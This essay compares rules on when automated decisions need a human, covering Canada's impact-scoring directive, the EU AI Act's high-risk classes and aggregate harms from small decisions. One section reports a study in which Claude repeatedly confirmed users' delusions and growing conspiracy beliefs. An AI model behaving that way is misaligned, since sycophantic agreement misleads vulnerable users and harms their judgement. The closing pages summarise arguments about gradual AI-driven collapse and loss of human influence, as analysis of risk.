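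The threshold depended on an estimate made before the strike, and such estimates can be badly wrong. For *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq from the later campaign against Islamic State. They found that one in five of the coalition's strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. If planners expect no civilian deaths, a junior officer decides on the strike, however many people are actually in the building.

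## Turning consequences into a score: Canada's four impact levels

Rumsfeld's approval depended on one number, the expected civilian deaths. Canada's federal government instead adds up points for dozens of features of an automated system, and the total determines whether software may decide a case or a person must. The rule is in the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the department that supports the committee of ministers overseeing government administration.

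The directive applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, including software that only gives an officer a score or summary to use in an administrative decision, such as whether to admit someone to Canada. But the government excludes systems that automate calculations or apply clear criteria from legislation, because they do not replace anyone's judgement. Software that applied the benefits office's new formula would therefore probably need no assessment, however serious a mistake in it might be. The Canada Revenue Agency, the tax authority, is exempt because of its founding law.

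### How a project earns points

Before launching a system, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. This online questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps the department takes to manage the risk. The risk questions cover six areas and are worth up to 169 points.

| Risk area | What it covers | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, vulnerable clients, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
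| System | What the system can do and who built it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its results and keeps learning in use | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision and the service it belongs to | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, money and the environment, how long they last and whether anyone can reverse them | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, quality and bias | 16 | 55 |

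A project's impact level depends on its risk score as a percentage of 169 points. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. Ten are for consulting people, and 67 are for measures such as checking data, keeping audit trails, letting people contest decisions and protecting privacy. Mitigation lowers the risk score by 15%, but only if the project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points.

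### What each level requires

The directive has four levels, and the requirement for a human final decision begins at the third.

| Level | Score | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system | Expert reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | Software may | Assistant deputy minister | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | Software may | Assistant deputy minister | At least one |
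| III, high | 51–75% | A human must | Deputy head, the department's top official | At least one |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | A human must | Treasury Board | At least two |

These requirements come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft. The 2023 version of the directive had the same rule on final decisions but required no approval for systems at Levels I and II. The Secretariat amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* lists the main changes as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, better testing and closer alignment with other policies. It does not mention any change in who makes the final decision, so the requirement for a human to make it very probably still starts at Level III.

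Under the draft, human oversight at Levels I and II means that staff take part in quality assurance and can override the software. From Level III, people must also review the system's outputs for accuracy and make the final decision. Some other safeguards start at different levels. From Level II, for example, a person who is refused a benefit must receive an explanation.

### One project at two levels

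Suppose a department's system earns 93 of the 169 risk points, which is 55%. That puts it at Level III, so an officer must make every final decision. Now suppose the department also earns 62 mitigation points, just above the 61.6 that make up 80% of the maximum. The score becomes:

93 × 0.85 = 79.05

79.05 ÷ 169 = 46.8%

The system is now at Level II, where software may make the final decisions alone. The deduction is 15% of the project's score. Subtracting 15 percentage points would have left it with 40%.

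The department would have received no deduction with 61 mitigation points, and the same deduction with 77 as with 62. A single point can therefore remove the requirement for a human decision, but only for projects with a risk score between 51% and about 59%, which the deduction moves from Level III to Level II. Projects between 76% and about 88% drop from Level IV to Level III, where they still require a human decision but no longer need the Treasury Board's approval.

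Departments must complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. The Government of Canada warns that carrying out the measures required at a given level does not itself change the level; only a new assessment can. Because the second assessment includes the mitigation questions, a department that starts at Level III can add safeguards during development and finish at Level II.

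The deduction gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards, and some safeguards provide part of the protection that a human decision would. If applicants can easily contest a refusal, staff will correct some of the software's mistakes. A privacy assessment is also useful, but it does not make a wrongful refusal less likely, and its points count towards the same deduction. A department can qualify without consulting anybody, because the other measures are worth 67 points and it needs only 62. The tool's description does not explain why the deduction is 15% or why it starts at 80%.

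### How much the consequences count

Decision and impact, the two areas that deal most directly with consequences, account for 60 of the 169 points, or 36%. The data questions account for 55. A project with the maximum for decision and impact and no points elsewhere would land at Level II. It would need about 27 more points to reach Level III, where a human has to decide. A project with no points for decision or impact could still reach Level III, because the other four areas add up to 109 points, or 64%.

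Neither extreme is likely, because software that makes serious decisions about people usually handles sensitive data as well. But less extreme cases could also be ranked in the wrong order. A simple rule-based program that refuses people entry to Canada might score 55 of the 60 points for decision and impact but only 28 elsewhere, because it is easy to explain and uses little data. Its total would be 83, or 49%, so it would be allowed to refuse people without a human decision. A learning system that handles minor permits might score 25 for decision and impact and 70 elsewhere. Its total would be 95, or 56%, so an officer would have to decide each permit. The directive associates Level IV with irreversible effects, but the level depends on the total score, so low scores elsewhere can outweigh irreversibility.

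The questions about data and algorithms belong in the assessment because, for example, poor data makes mistakes more likely. But expected harm is the likelihood of a mistake multiplied by its severity, and the questionnaire adds its factors together. An irreversible effect therefore earns the same points whether the software is almost always right or often wrong, and sensitive data earns points even when a mistake would do the applicant very little harm. Adding is simpler, since officials rarely know the error rate of a system they haven't built yet. The Secretariat could keep adding points and still require a human whenever an answer on severity or reversibility is in the highest category, whatever the total.

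The total also depends on the number of questions. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the questionnaire then had 51 risk and 34 mitigation questions. It now has 65 and 41. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit research group, notes that officials have adjusted the scoring as they added questions. An unchanged system can therefore receive a different percentage, so comparing an old score with a new one makes little sense.

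### People affected and unknown answers

The published description of the six risk areas does not list the number of people affected as a topic. That description summarises the questions without listing them all, so the assessment could still include a question on numbers. It mentions large numbers of clients and high service volumes only as reasons to review an assessment more often. In the fourth review, the Secretariat proposed questions about which groups a system would affect most and how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone.

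If no question covers the number of people affected, a system that decides a thousand applications a year scores the same as an otherwise identical one that decides a million. Extending a system to a different group of clients requires a new assessment, but the score might not change. The impact questions do cover harm to communities and ecosystems, which a test limited to individuals would miss. A loss of a few dollars each for a million people scattered across the country is harder to classify as either individual or community harm.

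Officials who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department earns nothing for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but incautious for risk questions, because a risk nobody has investigated gets the lowest score available. A risk question is worth 2.6 points on average, so four unknown answers could take the project with 93 points down to about 83, or 49%. It would move from Level III to Level II without any safeguards, only because the department knew less about it.

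The rule is convenient early in a project, when a department may not have chosen its data or supplier. By the second assessment the department should know more, and its score can rise. The same rule appeared in an earlier version of the Government of Canada instructions, and the fourth review kept it. Giving unknown answers the highest score would exaggerate the risk of some projects, but it would also give departments a reason to find out. The present rule also helps departments that would rather not know, and score manipulation is a problem with all kinds of thresholds.

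Expert reviewers provide the main check. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) requires them to first compare the answers with the available evidence and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should pause until the department has dealt with them. The department chooses the reviewers, though the guide recommends people from outside the department and requires reviewers to declare conflicts of interest.

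A project that would score 48 points (28%) with complete answers belongs at Level II. Three unknown answers of average weight would lower its score to about 40 points (24%), which would place it at Level I. Level I projects need no reviewers, so nobody outside the department would have to check the answers.

### What departments have published

Departments must publish their assessments on the Open Government Portal. The published forms show the points for each answer, so outsiders can see how a department reached its level. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, for example, covers a prototype AI assistant meant to help clear a backlog of pay cases. The department rated it Level II, so the directive does not require a person to make the final decision in each case, though the word "assistant" suggests that staff may still make those decisions. Employment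 and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers machine learning meant to reduce the work of recalculating Employment Insurance claims when new information arrives.

Few such forms existed in the early years. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies counted five since April 2019. They attributed this partly to the directive applying only to newer systems and partly to the pandemic, which had taken up departments' resources. They also thought some institutions might not have known about the directive. The Secretariat had not disciplined anyone for breaking the rules.

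The overview of the fourth review doesn't break down assessments by level, so it is hard to tell how often the line between Levels II and III makes a practical difference. If few projects reach Level III, the reason could be that departments mostly automate decisions with modest consequences, that safeguards and unknown answers lower the scores, or that the weights make Level III hard to reach.

Bitar and colleagues were policy staff at the Secretariat, and their report did not represent the government's official view. They criticised the directive for leaving out decisions about federal employees and for requiring bias tests of the data but not of the model that uses it. They also found that it did not properly consider whether a department had a good reason to automate, and that it was unclear about when departments had to publish their assessments. They warned that even the human decision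 at Levels III and IV might not work as intended, because people tend to trust automated results. In April 2023 the government amended the directive to extend its scope, add rules on bias testing and include questions about the reasons for automating in the assessment.

The fourth review addressed compliance by proposing that a senior official approve each assessment and send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive's requirements before it goes into use. It also proposed a list of unacceptable uses, such as police action based only on a predicted probability of crime, which would rule out some systems whatever their score.

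Benoit Deshaies, who co-wrote the third review, acknowledged in the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* that the quality of assessments varies, although he thought it had improved over five years. Departments did not have to work with his team on the questionnaire, but he suggested that those that did produced more robust assessments.

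## Sorting by use instead of size: the EU AI Act's high-risk categories

Canadian officials score each project, but the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers companies as well as public bodies, classifies AI systems mainly by their purpose. Software that ranks job applicants is normally "high-risk" whether it ranks 40 people or 4 million, while software that recommends films normally isn't, however many people use it.

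High-risk systems are legal, but their developers, which the Act calls providers, must document them, manage their risks and build in ways for people to oversee them. Deployers have lighter duties. The Act also bans some practices. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring. The Act sets a separate threshold for general-purpose models, based on computing power.

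### Two routes into the class

The first route is through product safety law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product such as a lift, toy or medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. Annex I of the Act lists the relevant product laws.

Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes software that adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance to save fuel. Even if its developer presents it purely as an efficiency feature, it counts as a safety component because a failure could cause a fire or fill a kitchen with carbon monoxide. Most smart-home appliances stay outside the high-risk class because their failure means discomfort or a higher energy bill. The test is how severe the harm would be, regardless of how many appliances the company sells.

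EU legislators narrowed this route in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, software used only for convenience, performance or similar purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The gas software would probably still qualify under that exception. Legislators also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must now write matching requirements into the EU's machinery rules.

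The second route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the listed uses count. Under essential services, for example, the list includes deciding who qualifies for public benefits, scoring people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and prioritising emergency calls.

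The Act would treat the benefits office's three jobs differently if the office were in an EU country. Software that decides whose payments to suspend would be high-risk, because Annex III covers reducing and revoking benefits. Letter-sorting would probably be exempt, because the Act's preamble gives classifying incoming documents as an example of a task with limited risk. The formula would very likely not be covered at all, as it probably wouldn't be under Canada's rules, because the Act applies only to software that infers how to produce its outputs, and a program that applies a formula written by staff does not.

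### The exit in Article 6(3)

A developer can take a system out of the high-risk class, even though Annex III lists its use, if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, the system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision and must meet at least one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how officials would interpret those conditions.

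| Condition | Likely to qualify | Unlikely to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Replacing its conclusion with a different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding completed eligibility checks that depart from earlier practice | Proposing an outcome for a live case |
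| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions that apply to a benefit claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

The European Commission treats these conditions as the whole test. A developer that meets one doesn't have to prove separately that the remaining risk is small, but it must read the conditions narrowly and in light of the rule on material influence. This makes the exemption simpler to apply than the wording of Article 6(3) suggests, though someone still has to judge when a preparatory task starts to influence the result.

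Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's work performance, finances or reliability. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The person profiled doesn't have to be the one the decision is about. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that looks for unusual patterns in a company's hiring decisions. It could meet the condition on past decisions, but it stays high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

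### One recruitment tool, step by step

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications, gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and shows a recruiter the 20 with the highest scores. The software learned to score from the careers of people hired earlier.

The CV software counts as AI because it infers its scores from data, but a simple filter that removes everyone without a driving licence might not. No product safety law covers CV software, so the product route doesn't apply. The software falls under Annex III because the employment section there lists the analysis and filtering of job applications.

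The developer then looks for an exemption. Scoring people is more than a narrow procedural task. The recruiter hasn't yet done any work for the software to improve, and there are no completed decisions for it to compare. Scoring also goes beyond preparing for an assessment, because a score is already an evaluation of the applicant. Even if one of these arguments worked, the tool would still be high-risk because it predicts work performance from personal data, which is profiling.

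Having a recruiter make the final choice doesn't by itself take the tool out of the AI Act's high-risk class. The European Commission reasons that a person's involvement doesn't change what the software is for. That involvement can, however, help to show that a task is narrow or preparatory. The recruiter's role could also keep the tool outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but not if the recruiter simply follows the score.

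Now suppose the company sells a simpler version, which converts scanned CVs into text, files them by vacancy and marks exact duplicates. This is probably a narrow procedural task without profiling, so the company can exempt the tool from the high-risk rules. It must write down its reasons before selling the tool and register the tool in an EU database.

An employer might later connect this sorter to an AI agent that reads the files and drafts a shortlist. The Commission's draft treats systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The combination would be high-risk, and the sorter would lose its exemption even though nobody had changed it. A component could stay exempt only if it is separable and does not shape the material used for the decision. The rule expressly covers agents that work through linked actions, and it closes a gap much like the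 one that worried the Court of Justice in SCHUFA.

According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), an organisation that builds an agent to sift CVs, or adapts a general-purpose AI tool to do so, can take on the developer's duties. It would then have to produce the technical documentation, declare that the system conforms with the Act and register it. A small employer that set up such an agent in an afternoon may be unable to do this.

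The maker of the general-purpose tool may also be subject to the high-risk rules. If it presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission would presume that the chatbot's purpose includes the high-risk uses. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not help if the company's advertising showed the chatbot ranking CVs. This reading is broad, and a court might not accept all of it, but it follows from classifying systems by purpose. Otherwise, a developer could describe the purpose one way to regulators and another to customers.

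The number of applicants did not affect any of these steps. Suppose the tool unfairly puts one applicant in 100 at the bottom of the list. A firm with 40 applicants can expect to wrong somebody about once every two or three rounds of hiring, while a job site with 4 million applicants would wrong 40,000 people. Both use a high-risk system, and the developer has the same duties in both cases.

### Where magnitude enters

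The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This definition leaves out the number of people harmed.

Scale does matter when the Commission changes the list. Article 7 allows it to add a use to Annex III if the use falls within one of the eight areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. In comparing the risks, the Commission must consider how widely organisations use the system or are likely to, how severe the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or fall heavily on one group. It must also consider whether people can realistically opt out, how much power the deployer has over them, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. An outcome that harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights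 does not count as easily reversible.

Severity, reach and reversibility therefore help determine which uses belong on the list, but once the list is set, they don't affect whether a system counts as high-risk. The Commission must review the list every year and can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that overall protection does not fall. Adding a ninth area would take new legislation. The manipulative children's game in the ICO's example fits none of the eight existing areas, though the Act's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities might cover the worst versions.

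Scale has a few smaller effects. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk and context of use. Public bodies and some private deployers must record how often they will use a high-risk system and which groups it is likely to affect. The July 2026 amendments also give the Commission, instead of national regulators, supervision of AI systems built into very large online platforms, partly because of the platforms' reach. Passing 45 million users can therefore change who supervises a system, but it can't make the system high-risk.

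### Oversight, and one rule about two people

For high-risk systems, the Act generally requires that humans oversee the AI, not that a human make the decisions. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Deployers must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

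The AI Act does not require a person to approve each of the recruitment tool's outputs. Under the Act, an employer could let the tool reject every applicant who scores below 40 while a trained member of staff monitors it and can intervene. Any requirement for a human decision would come from Article 22 of the GDPR, an older law that might prohibit this arrangement.

The AI Act comes closer to requiring a human decision for one use, remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in CCTV footage with a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the right competence, training and authority have each verified it. This rule does not cover software that only confirms that travellers are who they claim to be, as at a passport gate.

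Even here, two people must check a match whether it would lead to an arrest or only a conversation, so the threshold doesn't depend on the consequences. EU or national law can also lift the requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely to use the technology, and their mistakes can get someone detained.

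### Drafts, delays and the register

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish drafts until 19 May. The consultation was due to close on 23 June according to Mondaq and Data Protection Report, but on 23 July according to the European Commission's help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). In early September that page still listed the guidelines as drafts awaiting formal adoption. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

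The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union said it did this because technical standards and the setting up of national authorities were delayed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that standards bodies had by then published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

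If a recruitment tool goes on sale in the EU before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Until then, new customers can keep buying the unchanged model. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but tools for private employers have no such deadline. Applicants will have less protection if regulators don't treat routine retraining of a model as a significant change.

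In November 2025 the Commission proposed that developers should no longer have to register the systems they exempt under Article 6(3). Legislators kept the requirement but shortened the entry. Developers must still name the condition they rely on, but no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons or the countries where they sell the system. National authorities can request the full assessment. Applicants and journalists will be able to see that a developer claims its tool performs a narrow procedural task, but will have little public information to check the claim.

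### How real systems sort

Early attempts to classify AI systems by use had mixed results, although the approach is supposed to be easy to predict. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, sorted 106 company systems under the draft Act. It placed 18% in the high-risk class and 42% outside it, and could not classify the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been from 18% to 58%, while the Commission had expected 5% to 15%.

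In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), Hauer and colleagues classified AI products and projects from a German public register under the Commission's original 2021 proposal. They estimated that the Act would regulate only about 30% of them in any way, and they, too, often found it unclear whether a provision applied. Neither sample was representative. Companies that offer their systems to a study of regulation may differ from the rest, and a public register probably contains more showpieces than routine office software.

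Both studies also predate the Act's final wording, including the present Article 6(3), and the Commission's examples. The exemption in that article should reduce the high-risk share, and the examples should settle some of the unclear cases. Counts under the final text are hard to find, so the 40% is best read as a sign of how unclear the categories were without guidance.

### Predictable categories and the harm they miss

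The best argument for categories is that developers and regulators can apply them before anyone makes a decision. A company selling a recruitment tool knows that the tool ranks applicants, even if it doesn't know whether customers will use it on 40 people or 4 million. A regulator can check the tool's purpose from the sales material without estimating harm.

Classifying AI by use also prevents organisations from avoiding the rules by making their numbers look smaller. If an employer divides a million applicants among 20 subsidiaries, its hiring software is still high-risk in each. An applicant unfairly rejected by a small firm gets the same safeguards as one rejected by a multinational. Organisations can still try to avoid the rules by describing a ranking tool as a sorting tool.

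Critics of the list, such as Novelli and colleagues in *Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2023), argue that static categories based on broad fields of application can misjudge the size of the risk. They propose assessing specific scenarios, including how exposed and how vulnerable the people affected are. This would distinguish the firm with 40 applicants from the job site with 4 million. But it would require information that developers rarely have when they put a system on sale, and two honest assessors could reach different answers.

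The high-risk list covers software that prices life insurance for 500 people but not software that prices home insurance for 10 million. It can also leave out a use with more severe consequences than one it includes. In the European Commission's draft, checking the creditworthiness of a business owner who is backing her company's loan falls outside the credit category, since the company is the main beneficiary. She may stand to lose more than someone applying for a credit card, whose credit scoring is on the list.

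The harmful systems the list omits seem a more serious problem than the trivial ones it includes. Developers of trivial systems on the list have to do some paperwork and testing, and the exemption removes some of those systems from the high-risk category. A harmful system outside the list has none of the high-risk duties, however large its effects. Legislators could keep the list and add a numerical threshold for uses outside it.

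South Korea combines a list with a test of effect. Under its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, a system is "high-impact" if it operates in a listed area, such as health care, hiring or loan screening, and may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. Operators must assess this in advance and can ask the science ministry to confirm the result. Their duties include human supervision, but no general rule requires a person to decide. Because the effect is part of the definition, a trivial tool in a listed area can fall outside it without meeting one of the EU's four conditions. Operators are less certain whether a system is covered, so the ministry's confirmation is more useful to them. As in the EU, a harmful system outside the listed areas is left out of the category.

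## How many small decisions add up to a large effect

Systems outside the EU and South Korean lists may make only minor decisions and still do serious harm in total. Their errors may add up, or fall repeatedly on the same people. Some decisions have an effect only when enough others coincide with them, and some gradually change conditions that a whole population shares. A threshold applied to each decision separately misses all of these harms, though for different reasons.

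### Adding up errors

Suppose an energy company's software recommends tariffs to a million customers a year. It recommends the wrong one to 2% of them, and each of those customers pays €150 more than necessary. In total, 20,000 people overpay by €3 million. As with the phone company that overcharged a million customers, hardly any of these errors would be serious enough on its own to fall under Article 22.

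This kind of harm is easy to estimate because it grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Staff could recalculate the best tariff for 1,000 customers chosen at random. If they found 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be about 1.1% to 2.9%, which corresponds to customer losses of €1.7 million to €4.3 million a year. A threshold applied to each decision separately would not trigger this check.

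Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Who's in Charge* with 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, for example because Claude agreed with a delusion, and rated 0.076% of all the conversations as severe. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a volume they assumed, that would be about 76,000 severe cases a day.

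The figure of 76,000 counts conversations with the potential for harm. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, which would be 48,000 a day at the same volume. They think the true figure is probably higher, because people seldom return to a chatbot to say what happened next. A Claude model did the rating, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

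Complaints would probably not have revealed the problem. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

### Small losses for the same household

The total loss doesn't show who bears it. Suppose a family has €100 left each month after rent, food and heating. A benefits office starts deducting €40 a month to recover an overpayment, an insurer's software raises a premium by €35, and a phone company's software moves the family to a plan that costs €45 more. The family is now €20 short every month. If the same three changes had each affected a different family with the same budget, all three families could still have paid the rent. Each organisation sees only its own change, which is less than €50.

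How errors cluster can matter more than how many there are. Suppose a million people each receive 12 automated decisions a year, and 2% of the decisions are wrong. If the errors fall at random, about 1,500 people suffer three or more. If the errors all fall at random within one tenth of the population, perhaps because the software misreads irregular incomes, about 44,000 people do. Both cases have 240,000 errors, so if each error does the same harm, the expected-harm formula gives the same result for both.

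Measuring how small decisions add up for a household would require records that follow it across several organisations, and each organisation normally holds only its own. Robodebt in Australia and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal are better documented, but in both cases a single agency's demands were often enough on their own to cause hardship.

Sharma and colleagues observed accumulation on a smaller scale, within single conversations. They sorted the conversations that could distort beliefs into groups, and in most groups the problem grew as the conversation went on. In one group, users began with a suspicion that someone was targeting them. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, Claude kept confirming that technical glitches and coincidences were evidence, while the users' accounts grew into conspiracies involving relatives, colleagues or intelligence services. A single confirming reply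 would look minor to anyone who reviewed it alone.

The researchers also argue that such episodes compound over a lifetime, as people who act on distorted beliefs end up in situations they never wanted. They did not measure this, because privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations.

### Effects that need several decisions at once

The energy company would cause some harm even if it made only a few errors. Other decisions have no effect until enough organisations have made the same one. Economists found an example at German petrol stations, where automatic pricing software became widely available in 2017.

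Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly in ways typical of algorithms. Most of these changes came at about the time the software became widely available, which suggests that the method worked. Because stations that adopt such software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, the researchers used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption at its stations.

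After stations adopted the software, their margins (the difference between what they charge and what they pay for fuel) rose, but only if they had local competitors. In the 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues reported that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted. Two of the economists, Clark and Ershov, conclude that the software may have weakened competition. The result for stations without competitors supports this conclusion, because their margins should have risen too if the software had raised margins simply by predicting demand better.

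An assessor who studied the first station's software before the second station adopted software too would have correctly found no effect on margins. The second station made the same decision as the first, but the whole increase in margins came after it. No sample of the first station's prices would have predicted this, so the check that worked for the energy company would fail here. The increase is also small for each driver. If the price rose by one cent a litre, filling a 50-litre tank would cost 50 cents more, and a town that bought 10 million litres a year would pay an extra €100,000.

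The finding depends on adoption dates that the economists inferred. It also comes from very small markets, with only two competing stations, so it doesn't show how many stations in a large city would have to adopt before prices rose. Effects can also coincide without competition, as when organisations that rely on the same model make the same mistakes.

### Changing what everyone sees

Social media companies use software to decide the order in which each user sees posts. It hardly matters whether one post appears third or thirtieth, but the ranking as a whole determines much of the news that people see. The best evidence on the ranking's political effects comes from experiments, and their results conflict.

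In 2023 the social network X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

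Among those users, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on current issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to lack a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their shift on an index of all the questions about policy and current events was small, at 0.12 standard deviations. The algorithm did not measurably change which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

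Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. This agrees with an earlier experiment that academics ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Moving users to a chronological feed changed the political content they saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but did not detectably change their attitudes or polarisation.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry arises because users who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed in their feeds even if they had turned the algorithm off again. This is plausible, but people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the survey did not capture. The result for switching the algorithm on comes from only about 1,200 people, and Republicans and independents seem to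 account for most of it.

The change in what people saw is better established than the change in what they thought. Among users who let the researchers record their feeds, posts from news organisations made up about 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the algorithmic one. Activists' posts made up about 22% of the chronological feed and 27% of the algorithmic one, and neither difference required anyone to make a decision about an individual user.

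Experiments like these also have difficulty measuring effects that a whole population shares, because they compare individuals who live in the same society. If an algorithm leads politicians and journalists to talk more about crime, people with a chronological feed will hear more about crime too, and comparing the two groups won't reveal the change. A null result neither rules out an effect on the public as a whole nor provides evidence of one, so anyone who claims a larger effect needs other data.

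### Harm to society at large

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. When police use biased facial recognition, the individual harm is to the person they wrongly single out, and the collective harm is the sum of the harm to everyone in that position. Smuha argues that the practice also causes societal harm, which affects even people the system never scans, because they have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. On her view, even a threshold on the total harm to individuals would miss this societal harm.

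Smuha also explains why individual rights rarely stop such harm. People often don't know that a system has affected them, or they have consented to it. Others find the loss too small to be worth challenging, which she calls the "threshold problem". She proposes borrowing from environmental law, which has faced similar difficulties with pollution. Under her proposal, members of the public could obtain information about an AI system, comment on it and challenge it in court without showing that it had harmed them personally.

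Smuha acknowledges that harm to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. She suggests breaking it into parts, as existing international indices do. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022) builds on her work but gives less weight to scale, arguing that a system doesn't have to be large to harm society through its connections with advertisers or commercial media.

A more basic objection is that individuals are still the ones who have an interest in living among equals. If so, societal harm is a sum of individual harms, including a tiny loss for every citizen. People disagree morally about whether these tiny losses can together outweigh a few grave ones, but either way, anyone who assesses a system only by its effects on the people it scans will miss the tiny ones.

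Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that AI could cause an irreversible collapse of civilisation through many smaller disruptions, without any single superintelligent system. In her account, each disruption weakens institutions a little, the effects spread between the economy, politics and the military, and eventually an ordinary shock does damage that a society with stronger institutions could have repaired. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. Trading algorithms are a familiar small-scale example, since one error can set off a chain of automated responses.

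Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and violations of rights have already weakened society when an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust official information, and regional conflicts become wars. Researchers have measured some of these steps separately, but nobody has measured the whole sequence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and non-linear, with many agents contributing. This describes the idea more precisely but does not test it.

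Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The second is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. She considers this complexity an advantage because it points to what regulators should monitor. This reply is weaker, because monitoring helps only if regulators know roughly where the danger begins, and she leaves setting those thresholds to other work.

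Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a different outcome, in which people gradually lose influence over society. As AI replaces human work, companies depend less on workers, governments depend less on citizens, and AI systems produce more of the culture. Institutions then have less reason to serve human interests, even though no AI system has seized power. They present this as an argument about where incentives lead, not a finding.

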